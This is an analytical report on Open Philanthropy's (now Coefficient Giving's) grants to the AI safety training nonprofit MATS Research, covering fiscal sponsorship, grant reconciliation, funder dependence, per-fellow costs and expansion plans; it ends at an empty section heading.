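# Open Philanthropy's direct grants to MATS Research since 2024

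## How MATS became an independent nonprofit and how grants reach it

MATS Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that trains people to do AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It runs a ten-week fellowship, originally called the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, that pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher as mentor. In its call for summer 2025 applicants, MATS (2025) promised fellows at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus one-to-one check-ins with a research manager, a staff member who coaches fellows and helps when a project gets stuck. Fellows also got a shared office, housing in Berkeley, travel costs, computing resources and a $12,000 stipend. Some stay on for another six to twelve months, by default in London.

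Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that for most of its history directed the money of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes its role for most of those years as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". This role helps explain why Open Philanthropy chooses the grants but the money comes from an account in someone else's name.

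### MATS under a sponsor

Until 2024, MATS ran as a project of another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). BERI (2024) describes its main work as helping university groups that study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) with tasks that are hard to do through a university's administration. At the time, it worked with 37 such groups and had a full-time core staff of two. MATS was not a university group, but it needed BERI's legal standing to receive charitable money.

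This arrangement is usually called fiscal sponsorship. A donor makes the grant to the sponsor because the project is not a charity and often is not a legal entity. The sponsor books the money as its own income and must use it for the purpose the donor named. In the fullest form of sponsorship, it also hires the project's staff, signs the leases and contracts, pays the bills and reports everything on its own tax return. The project's leaders still choose the participants and run the program, but as the sponsor's employees. If the money is lost or misused, the sponsor is accountable. In a looser form, the project already has a legal existence and the sponsor only passes grants along.

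BERI's tax filings fit the full form of fiscal sponsorship, since the people running MATS were legally BERI employees. Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* profile, which draws on the 2023 return, lists MATS among BERI's own programs and shows MATS co-founder Christian Smith on BERI's payroll at $137,700. Lucido Data's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* breakdown of pay for that year lists two MATS co-directors among BERI's best-paid employees.

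The last large grants under this arrangement date from November 2023, when Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to BERI, totaling $2,641,368, for its collaboration on MATS with AI Safety Support, a separate charity. That month Open Philanthropy also recommended $732,631 to AI Safety Support for the winter 2023-24 program, which it described as a collaboration with BERI. Together the grants came to about $3.37 million for MATS, but none of it was payable to an organization called MATS, so searching a grants database by recipient would have found nothing under that name.

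By then, Open Philanthropy was already in the habit of splitting the money between two recipients. For the fourth cohort, it recommended $428,942 to BERI and made a separate grant to AI Safety Support. BERI had run the second cohort with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative on three grants totaling $1,008,127, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry for that cohort. Open Philanthropy doesn't specify in these entries who paid for what. AI Safety Support paid fellows' stipends later on, and most likely did so in 2023 too, while BERI covered staff and running costs.

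### When the new charity began

A project that leaves its sponsor first files articles of incorporation with a state, creating a corporation that has its own board and can sign contracts and employ people. It then applies to the Internal Revenue Service, on Form 1023, for recognition as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. If the application succeeds, the IRS sends a determination letter. The specimen letter reproduced in Lilly Endowment (2024) states that the organization owes no federal income tax, that donors can deduct their gifts, and that the exemption runs from a given effective date. That date can be earlier than the letter, because a charity that applies within 27 months of its formation is normally exempt from the day it was formed.

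From then on, the new corporation carries out the sponsor's former duties. It holds the bank account and leases, employs the staff, and files its own tax return, and its own board is responsible for how the money is used.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page at first seems inconsistent about when MATS incorporated. It dates BERI's sponsorship to "prior to 2024" and covers only the period after "our independent incorporation", which suggests that MATS incorporated in 2024. But the founding documents on the same page include a Form 990-N for 2023. The 990-N is a short annual notice for very small charities, normally those taking in $50,000 a year or less, and an organization that did not exist in 2023 would have had no reason to file one.

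MATS's tax return for 2024, available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, gives 2023 as the year of formation and California as the legal home. Every balance at the start of 2024 is zero, and so is every figure for the year before, so the corporation existed by the end of 2023 but had no money until 2024. The first payment on MATS's list is $1,000 from BERI on January 29, 2024. Another $499,000 followed four days later, so the $1,000 was probably a test of the new bank account.

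MATS posts its articles of incorporation, which give the exact day of incorporation, and its determination letter, which gives the effective date of its tax exemption. The exemption probably also dates from 2023, since exemptions are usually backdated. It was in place for the 2024 return, which MATS filed as a 501(c)(3) public charity in its first five years.

That return lists Joshua Jacobson as board president, Michael Aird as secretary and Abigail Olvera as treasurer. All three counted as independent, were unpaid and worked about an hour a week. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, the co-executive directors, ran the organization full time, now on MATS's payroll instead of BERI's. MATS's current team page lists Kidd as both president and chief executive, and no longer lists Jacobson. It lists Aird as a board member. His main job is running the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser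 to donors that Coefficient Giving supported in its early days. The page also lists Olvera, Connor Campbell of the biodefense company Hadrian and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research. They have no MATS job titles, so they are probably the rest of the board, though the page does not say so.

MATS also has a British subsidiary, MATS Research UK Ltd. It is a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that British nonprofits often use, and the American charity is its only member and guarantor. On its 2024 return, MATS reported one office, two employees and $133,191 of spending in Europe.

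### How a grant travels now

Now that MATS is an independent charity, it can receive grants without a sponsor, though Open Philanthropy does not pay these "direct" grants itself. It evaluates the request and recommends an amount, and Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund makes the payment. The public entries distinguish these roles. For example, the *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry on Good Ventures' website lists the November 2023 grants and states that Open Philanthropy recommended them.

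A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when giving money to the charity, and later advises on where the money should go. The charity legally owns the money and makes the grant in its own name.

The first grant to MATS under its own name appears in both Open Philanthropy's records and MATS's. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* entry for June 2024 records two grants totaling $3,382,029. MATS's list of donations shows $3,000,000 on June 11 and $382,029 on November 15, which add up to the same total. It lists both as coming from Coefficient Giving "via" the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large host of donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name, which MATS uses even for payments made long before the renaming. In 2025 the money came directly from Good Ventures in May, through the National Philanthropic Trust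 in July, and through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation again in September.

As a result, Open Philanthropy can be missing from the tax data. Impala's *MATS Research Inc* profile, built for people who research charities, lists three funders for 2024: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with more than $4 million, followed by BERI and Founders Pledge. The profile doesn't show who decided to make the largest grants. These grants may also become harder to trace, because when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it replaced its central grants database with separate pages of featured grants for each of its funds.

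The route also matters for MATS's legal status. A charity of its type has to show that enough of its support comes from the public, and the test counts gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of total support. Grants from most other public charities count in full. In its 2024 return, MATS counted $5,850,562 of its $6,308,394 as public support and left out $457,832. The excluded amount equals the $584,000 from Founders Pledge minus 2% of the total, so MATS must have counted the money from the Silicon Valley foundation in full. Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation* shows that Good Ventures is not a public charity, so its own payments would normally fall under the 2% limit. MATS's status is not at risk at present, because a new charity does not have to pass the test in its first five years. But two grants of the same size, both chosen by Open Philanthropy, can add different amounts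 to MATS's public support depending on who sends the money.

### A gradual break

BERI was still spending money on MATS in 2024. Siviq's copy of BERI's tax return for that year lists MATS as a BERI program with $3,219,325 of expenses, or 45% of BERI's program spending. Grants to others made up $1,633,000 of those expenses. The remaining $1.59 million or so was BERI's own spending on MATS, more than half as much as the $2.93 million that the new charity spent in its first year. Some of BERI's own spending presumably went to the winter 2023-24 cohort, which it already had the money to run.

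BERI also sent money to MATS, which lists four payments totaling $1,500,000 between January and June 2024 and one of $450,000 on March 5, 2025. BERI's return gives the 2024 total as $1,521,400, and neither record explains the difference.

BERI's 2024 return is strong evidence that the $1.5 million it transferred to MATS that year was money donors had given for MATS rather than a new gift from BERI. BERI's two other programs made only $908,655 of grants between them that year, so the transfer must have been recorded under the MATS program. BERI's restricted funds, the money it holds for purposes that donors have named, also fell by $2.0 million during the year while its unrestricted funds rose a little, as one would expect if a sponsor were passing a project's balance to its successor. The evidence for the $450,000 transferred in 2025 is weaker and rests mostly on analogy with the 2024 transfer,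 though BERI still held $3.4 million of restricted funds at the end of 2024. BERI's *Transparency* page, last updated in July 2025, lists annual reports only up to 2023, so it has no narrative report on either transfer.

Even if all of it was MATS money, some may have come from funders other than Open Philanthropy. Cause IQ lists $881,000 from Founders Pledge among BERI's 2023 funding, partly for MATS's work in London. But some of the transferred money very likely came from the November 2023 grants, so including the BERI payments in a total of Open Philanthropy's support for MATS risks counting the same dollars twice.

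A list of grants to MATS Research would leave out the MATS funding that went to AI Safety Support. In May 2024, a month before the first grant to MATS Research, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to AI Safety Support totaling $2,381,609. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* entry has the same title as the June grant to MATS, "MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0", meaning the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts. Another $709,567 followed in October for an extension, which according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* entry was to let up to 10 mentors and scholars continue their research. Together, these grants total $3.09 million, nearly as much as the June grant to MATS.

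The second channel probably stayed open because of the stipends. MATS's 2024 return reports no grants to individuals, which fits with somebody else paying the fellows. When MATS advertised the summer 2025 program, more than a year after leaving BERI, it still told applicants that their $12,000 stipends would come from AI Safety Support.

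## The direct grants, the money received and reliance on one funder

Open Philanthropy's known grants to MATS Research under its own name total about $30 million, all from 2024 and 2025. Nearly four-fifths of that is one general support grant, which MATS may spend on any part of its work.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Focus area |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 (two grants) | Summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts (6.0 and 7.0) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
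| December 2024 | $660,000 | Research expenses of the winter 2024-25 cohort | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| 2025 | $2,321,550 (two grants) | Research projects of the winter 2024-25 cohort | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| May 2025 | $23,648,000 | General support for two years | Unclear |

The June 2024 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, which also summarizes the two 2025 grants in one sentence. The terms of the largest grant come from an aggregator's copy of Open Philanthropy's records, which is weaker evidence than a page from Open Philanthropy itself. But the amount is probably right, because MATS received almost exactly half of it two months later.

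Open Philanthropy organized its giving into focus areas. Capacity building means bringing people and organizations into work on catastrophic risks, so a training program fits there easily. The other area, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, is mostly for work on AI risk itself. Its list of grants includes the $660,000 for MATS alongside funding for university research, policy groups and AI benchmarks, though it also includes some training, such as a grant for AI safety bootcamps.

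Open Philanthropy explains very little in these entries. The June 2024 entry gives the amount, describes the program in two sentences, mentions the previous grant and names the focus area. It omits the number of fellows the money would support, what earlier cohorts had achieved, how the funder arrived at the amount, any doubts it had and how the total was divided between the two grants. Open Philanthropy used the same program description for its May 2024 grants to AI Safety Support, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* repeats the text almost word for word, so it adds no further reasons. The funder may have investigated the grants carefully, but an outsider can't use the entries to judge whether the decisions were good.

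### From project grants to general support

MATS has to spend a project grant on the purpose the funder named. It can't spend research money for the winter 2024-25 cohort on the summer 2025 cohort, or on a recruiter who works on every cohort, unless the funder agrees. General support doesn't have that restriction, so MATS can use it to hire permanent staff, sign a lease that outlasts one cohort, move money from the main program to extensions if the projects look promising, or keep some in reserve.

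MATS received the first $3,000,000 for the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts on June 11, 2024, when summer had nearly begun. It received the $660,000 for the winter cohort's research on December 30. MATS may well have been promised the money earlier, but a program that houses its fellows and pays for their travel has to make commitments months ahead. Two years of general support lets it make those commitments with the funding already agreed.

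This funder commonly gives general support. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation* profile, which draws on the foundation's tax return, lists general support of $10.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $6.6 million for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, among many others. MATS was late to get it by comparison, which is understandable because it had no money of its own until January 2024.

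However, MATS would lose most of its income at once if the funder declined to renew the general support, whereas being turned down for one project grant would remove only part of one cohort's budget.

### Checking the grants against the money received

The 2024 figures from MATS and Open Philanthropy match to the dollar. MATS lists the $660,000 in December and two payments that add up to the June 2024 award. Those two payments are probably the two grants that Open Philanthropy reported as one sum.

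The 2025 figures don't match. MATS received four payments from the funder that year:

| Date received | Amount | Paid by |
|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2025 | $1,520,150 | Good Ventures |
| May 7, 2025 | $3,038,300 | Good Ventures |
| July 23, 2025 | $11,823,980 | National Philanthropic Trust |
| September 12, 2025 | $3,629,280 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation |

The July payment was $20 less than $11,824,000, which is half of the $23,648,000 grant, perhaps because of a bank or transfer fee. The other three payments total $8,187,730. The only other 2025 entry is a pair of research grants totaling $2,321,550, which leaves $5,866,180 that no published grant accounts for.

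According to Kindora's record of Good Ventures' tax return, both May payments were for the "winter 24-25 cohort". Kindora labels them 2026, while MATS dates them to May 2025, but the amounts are identical and the label is probably the year of filing. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page shows that the foundation's financial year ends in June, so a return covering May 2025 could easily have been filed in 2026. Kindora's label for another MATS donor, Founders Pledge, is also a year later than MATS's date.

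So the two May payments were for the same cohort as the published pair, but they total $4,558,450, which is $2,236,900 more. They also arrived when a ten-week winter program would have been over. They may have funded extensions or reimbursed MATS for costs it had already covered from its own funds. The tax data don't include a purpose for the September payment, which came through a donor-advised fund. It seems more likely to be a grant that the funder never published, or an increase to an existing one, than an early part of the second half of the large grant. It could be the latter, but a funder that has just paid exactly half of a two-year grant has little reason to send an odd amount seven weeks later.

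The table may also count one grant twice. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* describes the $660,000 in nearly the same words that Open Philanthropy used for the 2025 pair, and both are for the winter 2024-25 cohort's research projects. The $660,000 could therefore be one of the two grants in that pair. The other would then be $1,661,550, and MATS lists no payment of that size.

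The titles and focus areas suggest two separate awards. The later one is titled "AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)", and Open Philanthropy often added a date to a title when it had funded the same thing before, as with its 2025 general support for the research group Epoch AI. It also filed the $660,000 grant and the pair under different focus areas. If the awards overlap, the known grants total $29.4 million instead of $30.0 million, and the unexplained part of the 2025 receipts rises to about $6.5 million.

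By the end of 2025, MATS had received $24.05 million from Open Philanthropy, more than the known grants add up to. The second half of the large grant would bring the total to about $35.9 million.

No public source confirms that the second half has arrived. In late October 2026, MATS's list showed no cash donations for 2026. Its only entry for the year was access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which MATS valued at $120,000. A charity of this size is unlikely to have gone ten months without a cash gift, so MATS had probably not yet added its 2026 cash donations. The missing entry is therefore poor evidence that Coefficient Giving withheld the money.

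### How much of MATS's money comes from one funder

Open Philanthropy's share of MATS's funding depends on how one counts the transfers from BERI. Most or all of that money had probably already been given for MATS, so counting BERI as an independent donor makes MATS's funding look more varied than it was.

| Cash listed by MATS | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
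| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| All other donors | $706,365 | $429,694 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 65% | 96% |
| Share if BERI is left out | 85% | 98% |

Open Philanthropy probably paid for more of the program in 2024 than even the higher figure suggests, because it also recommended $3.09 million to AI Safety Support that year for MATS. Adding that money and leaving out BERI raises its share for 2024 to 91%.

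The rise to 96% in 2025 came mostly from the size of the new grants, but money from the other donors also fell, by about 39%. The largest of them in 2024 was Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, with $584,000. Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* profile confirms that amount. Founders Pledge doesn't appear in MATS's list for 2025. The largest of the other donors that year was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on existential risk, with $289,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $68,294, and an individual, Tanmay Khattar, gave $12,000. Another $50,000 came through Schwab Charitable, which hosts donor-advised funds, so the original donor is unknown.

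MATS's tax return for 2024 broadly supports its list. The return gives total support of $6,308,394, exactly $60,000 more than the listed cash. MATS also lists $35,000 of computing credits from Anthropic for that year, which would explain over half of the difference if MATS counted them as income. Impala's profile of MATS, based on the same return, puts the largest grant at more than $4 million and revenue at $6.3 million, which implies a share of about 64%. The profile's automatically written summary contradicts these figures by stating that no funder provides 50% or more of MATS's revenue.

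The return also shows that MATS ended 2024 with $3.4 million in net assets, more than it had spent all year. That reserve is less comfortable than it looks, because $1,244,000 of the year's income arrived in the last five days, and at least the $660,000 was for a particular cohort's research.

### Is the dependence a problem?

The most obvious risk is that the money could stop. Without Coefficient Giving and BERI, MATS's listed cash for 2025 was about $430,000, less than two months of spending at the 2024 rate, and MATS has grown since. The funder is in no danger of running out of money. According to ProPublica, Good Ventures had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024 and had paid out $377 million over the previous year. What MATS received from Coefficient Giving in 2025 equals about 5% of that payout. The financial risk is therefore mainly that a few people change their minds, and MATS has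 no other funder nearly large enough to replace the money.

The funder's influence is harder to measure. An organization that gets nearly all its money from one funder has a reason to choose mentors and topics that funder will like, even if nobody asks it to. None of the grant entries shows the funder directing MATS's choices, and general support gives the funder fewer formal ways to do so than a series of project grants would. But MATS will still want its funding renewed, which gives the funder influence even without written conditions.

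MATS and its funder also work together on a mentoring stream, advertised on MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* page. Fellows work as junior grantmakers on the funder's technical AI safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The mentors are program officers Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau; the team's chief of staff, Ben Bateman; and Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck, who works on its operations. Fellows may process incoming proposals, interview outside experts, pitch neglected projects to possible grantees and draft part of a future call for proposals. They may also co-lead grant investigations and write them up, which suggests that the funder keeps much fuller reasoning internally than it publishes. According to the page, fellows will have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team.

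Such a stream can train people to give this money away well, and grantmakers who work with fellows every week will know the program better than they could from an application. But it creates conflicts of interest on both sides. A MATS fellow could help assess a proposal from a rival training program, a MATS mentor or another fellow who wants to start an organization. The mentors benefit from the fellows MATS sends them, while the organization they belong to decides on MATS's funding. The page mentions no rule on which grants fellows must stay away from, though the team may well have one.

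How serious the conflict is depends partly on who handles MATS's own grants. Open Philanthropy filed most of the project money under capacity building, which is separate from AI risk, so the mentors may have no say over it. The exception is the $660,000, which it filed under AI risk. If the technical team was also involved in the $23.6 million, the conflict would be much more direct.

MATS's board is not fully independent of Coefficient Giving either. Buck Shlegeris, who is probably a member, runs Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving also funds. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million. Michael Aird works at Longview Philanthropy, which had early support from Coefficient Giving. An expert board with no such ties would be hard to assemble in a field this small, but these people are not the best placed to tell MATS to risk offending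 its main donor.

MATS publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, along with its bylaws and a whistleblower policy. Charities normally use conflict-of-interest policies to make directors and staff disclose personal interests in a decision and stay out of the vote. This helps if a board member's employer wants a contract with MATS, for example. It helps much less with a donor that supplies 96% of the cash, because everyone at MATS has an interest in keeping that donor happy, which leaves no disinterested person to vote.

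The other donors are in principle a better answer to the concern about reliance on one funder, because they show that people outside Coefficient Giving have looked at MATS and chosen to fund it. But they gave $430,000 in 2025, which is too little to affect its independence. That would cover about ten extra fellows at the $40,800 each that MATS quotes.

MATS is also asking the public for money, which would bring in other donors. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted more for an additional cohort, larger existing ones and a residency for senior researchers. Kidd used the funder's new name and treated the 2026 programs as still to come, so the appeal probably dates from around the end of 2025. The new donors would pay for growth, while Coefficient Giving already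 covers the core. If MATS expands and those donors later leave, it could need its main funder more than before.

Much larger donors may emerge if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that the new AI wealth would then add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Even a tiny part of that could end MATS's reliance on one funder, but it would not necessarily make MATS more independent of the AI industry. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth, and MATS would have the same problem if it lived on gifts from their shareholders. It already accepts some help from the industry on a small scale. Besides the credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, it lists $100,000 of support from Google and research grants from the AI company Thinking Machines. Coefficient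 Giving's money also has ties to the industry, since Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company Meta builds AI models.

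## What the money pays for and how MATS plans to grow

The grants pay mainly for fellows, so cohort sizes are the simplest measure of how MATS uses the money. The cohorts have grown since winter 2023-24, though not steadily, and the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | about 40 |
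| Winter 2024-25 | 80 to 90 | not found |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) |
| Autumn 2026 | not found | not found |

The winter 2023-24 figures come from MATS's retrospective on that cohort. MATS's donation page describes its "most recent" cohort, without a date, as 90 fellows and over 40 mentors. This was almost certainly summer 2024, because *David Abecassis*, MATS's profile of a fellow from that summer, gives nearly the same numbers. In March 2025, MATS (2025) put its last two programs, which include winter 2024-25, at about 80 to 90 fellows. The next two rows are final counts from MATS's *Summer 2025* page and the note MATS (2026) published when the winter 2026 cohort ended.

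The figures on MATS's *Summer 2026* page are a plan, but MATS's running total of alumni offers a rough check. The total was 527 when MATS advertised the autumn cohort, before the summer cohort began, and 631 when it advertised winter 2027, an increase of 104. The total had risen by only 81 over the winter 2026 cohort, which had 87 fellows, perhaps because a few of them had taken part before. The summer cohort therefore probably had between 104 and 120 fellows, which would still make it the largest so far.

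MATS ran its first autumn cohort from September 28 to December 4, 2026, in Berkeley and London. Its *Autumn 2026* page doesn't list the cohort's size.

MATS had about three fellows for every mentor in winter 2023-24 and planned for 1.2 in summer 2026. This ratio doesn't measure how much mentoring each fellow gets, though. In one summer 2026 stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects, and a project could have several mentors. Other mentors take many fellows. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 over the years.

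### Why the cohorts were not larger

A shortage of mentors was not the main limit on growth. For winter 2024-25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have about 80 places. For summer 2025, 115 applied and 57 took part.

MATS's staff can't judge every kind of AI safety research themselves, so they ask outside advisers to rate the people who apply to be mentors. For winter 2024-25, they listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30. The 12 who joined came from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy groups and grantmakers. At least three advisers rated each application, except one that came in late. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and it took some with scores between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. It then decided how many fellows each mentor could have, and the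 mentors chose them. MATS has since named some of the advisers but keeps their ratings private.

MATS set those cut-offs partly to fit the 80 places, so with more places it could have accepted more mentors. But it couldn't have used all 223 without taking people its advisers rated poorly.

AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle AI, was an exception where more money would not have helped much. MATS approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security for the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 cohorts, and only seven more were interested in mentoring.

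MATS also had many more applicants than places. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026 that appears to use MATS's internal data, counts about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, about 120 offers and about 63 people on the waiting list. It also reports that mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but cohort sizes barely changed over that period, so the ratings are weak evidence of quality with 120 fellows or three cohorts a year.

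That leaves money, staff and space. Money surely mattered, since each fellow needs a stipend and housing in Berkeley. But after the first half of the $23,648,000 grant arrived in July 2025, the next cohort had 11 fewer fellows than the one before. MATS may have needed time to hire research managers and find housing, or it may have chosen to spend more on each fellow.

### What one fellow costs

MATS publishes the stipend and the computing budget, which pays for running experiments on AI models. Both have gone up, computing much more steeply.

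| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 10 weeks | $12,000 | not found |
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | about $12,500 | about $20,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $24,000, or up to $48,000 for technical work |

The winter 2024-25 stipend comes from MATS's call for applicants (MATS, 2024), and the summer 2026 package comes from its equivalent call. MATS advertised the autumn terms by the month, at $5,000 for the stipend and $8,000 for computing. The table counts ten weeks as two and a half months, following the method MATS uses for its winter 2027 totals. The $48,000 is three months at the $16,000 monthly maximum for technical fellows.

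The weekly stipend hardly changed until winter 2027, when it rose from about $1,250 to $1,600. The computing budget doubled from $1,000 a week in summer 2026 to $2,000 in autumn, and for technical fellows it can now reach $4,000. Fellows might not use all of the computing budget, so these amounts are upper limits on what MATS spends.

Fellows get housing, meals, travel, office space and support from research managers for free, and MATS doesn't price any of these separately. Spending on research managers' salaries doesn't rise smoothly with cohort size. A manager can often take on one more fellow at almost no extra cost, but with 20 more fellows MATS would probably need to hire another manager.

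MATS has given two figures for the cost of adding one more fellow. On its donation page, which describes the summer 2024 cohort, it gives a figure of about $25,000, excluding staff. In late 2025, Kidd gave a figure of $40,800 without listing what it included.

The stipend and computing budget in the summer 2026 package add up to $27,000. That would leave $13,800 of the $40,800 for everything else, or $1,150 a week over 12 weeks. Housing in Berkeley, two or three meals a day and a flight could use up most of that, so the $40,800 probably includes little or no staff time.

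The older figure of $25,000 fits this reading. Subtracting a $12,000 stipend leaves $13,000 for housing, food, travel and whatever computing fellows then received. Most of the $15,800 increase could therefore come from a higher stipend and a much bigger computing budget. If so, neither figure covers the full cost of running MATS, and multiplying either by the number of fellows underestimates the total.

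The $40,800 figure is also out of date. In winter 2027 the stipend and the lower computing budget alone come to $43,200. If everything else still costs $13,800, a fellow would cost about $57,000, and a technical fellow who used the whole computing budget would cost about $81,000.

### What a year of cohorts costs

The following totals are estimates from published rates, not figures from MATS's accounts.

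One year of the large grant is about $11.8 million, or $59,000 per fellow for 200 fellows, the number Kidd gave for two cohorts. The summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts had 185 fellows in total, which would make it about $64,000 per fellow. At a marginal cost of $40,800 per fellow, the main program would cost $8.2 million for 200 fellows, leaving about $3.7 million for staff, offices and extensions.

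Three cohorts of 120 fellows at $40,800 each would cost about $14.7 million, nearly $3 million more than the grant provides per year. At $57,000 per fellow, the estimate for winter 2027, they would cost about $20.5 million. Both totals leave out most staff costs, but they assume every cohort reaches 120 fellows, which MATS has not yet shown it can do.

### The extension

The extension may cost more than the main program. Ten or twelve weeks is often too short to finish a piece of research, so MATS lets fellows apply to continue with funding and a mentor. An extension in 2024 ran for four months, from April to July. Extensions now last six to twelve months, and fellows can work from Berkeley, London or elsewhere.

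MATS has described the acceptance rate for extensions inconsistently. It promised extensions to over 80% of fellows in its autumn 2026 announcement, but on its summer and winter pages it gives roughly the same percentage only for fellows who apply. The second version is more likely to be right, because MATS also reported that about 75% of all fellows continue, or roughly 80 people in a cohort of about 105.

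Each of these fellows gets a stipend of $7,680 a month and, on the autumn 2026 terms, $8,000 a month for computing. A six-month extension therefore costs up to $94,080 per fellow, more than twice the $40,800 for the main program. For 80 fellows, the estimated total is up to $7.5 million, or $3.7 million if they spent nothing on computing. A twelve-month extension would double these amounts.

These sums are large, but Open Philanthropy has paid for something similar before. Its October 2024 grant to AI Safety Support, for up to 10 mentors and scholars, came to at least about $71,000 per person.

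If MATS ran three cohorts of 120 a year and three-quarters of the fellows stayed on for six months, extensions would cost between $12.4 million in stipends alone and $25.4 million with full computing budgets. The number and length of extensions could therefore affect MATS's budget as much as an extra cohort. The $94,080 for one six-month extension with a full computing budget would pay for more than two extra fellows at Kidd's figure. Supporters can reasonably argue that funding a fellow halfway through a promising project is a better use of money than funding a newcomer, but MATS has published no comparison of the two.

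### The plans for 2026 and what happened

In late 2025 Kidd set out plans to expand the summer and winter 2026 cohorts to 120 fellows each, add a cohort in the fall, and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

The winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows, 33 short of the target. Kidd may have meant the winter cohort that starts in January 2027, since by late 2025 MATS would already have been choosing fellows for January 2026. But MATS calls the January 2026 cohort "Winter 2026", so on a plain reading MATS missed the target. It came much closer to its target in summer. The autumn cohort went ahead on time, and MATS now describes three fellowships a year as its normal schedule. The next fellowship runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027.

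The autumn cohort also had two new tracks, which are broad areas that applicants choose between. One was biosecurity, where mentors offered projects on protective equipment against engineered pathogens, early detection of outbreaks, and how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

The other new track was for founders and field-builders, people who start organizations or programs that help AI safety grow. Fellows spend ten weeks building and launching a project instead of writing a paper. For example, they could help build a prototype of a highly secure data center, organize events on the welfare of AI systems, or match job candidates with companies that the investor Halcyon backs.

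MATS explains the founders' track by arguing that AI safety has more promising ideas than managers to run them, and that money is growing faster than the field's ability to spend it. If this is right, training people who can run organizations is a sensible use of a large grant. But the same argument weakens the case for giving MATS more money to train researchers, which Kidd was asking for a few months earlier. The track is also further from MATS's original purpose than anything it had offered before.

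The residency took longer to launch. MATS opened applications on August 25, 2026, and closed them on October 31. Final offers are due in late December, and the first residents will start in early 2027. The program will take up to 30 residents a year for 6 to 24 months each, though Kidd had described a minimum of 12 months.

The residency's Bridge track is for experienced people from other fields, such as machine learning professors, who want to move into AI safety. Anchor offers a two-year research post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc, and Incubation is for people starting a research agenda or an organization. Residents set their own direction instead of working under a mentor as fellows do, and they have a progress review about every 12 weeks.

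Residents will cost far more than fellows. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, residents will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits, with up to $25,000 for relocation and no preset limit on computing. They can work from Berkeley, London or Washington, DC. Pay alone for 30 residents would total $4.7 million to $8.6 million a year. If most stayed for two years, MATS would have closer to 60 at a time and the cost would nearly double.

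Most of this spending will come after the large grant ends. If the two-year grant began in May 2025, it will end a few months after the first residents arrive and soon after the winter 2027 cohort finishes. MATS will have to pay a two-year resident who starts in early 2027 until 2029. It may already have a renewal or another source of money, and it can keep some general support in reserve. Otherwise, it is taking on commitments that will outlast the grant that now pays for most of its work.

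## How MATS compares with other programs and what is known of its results

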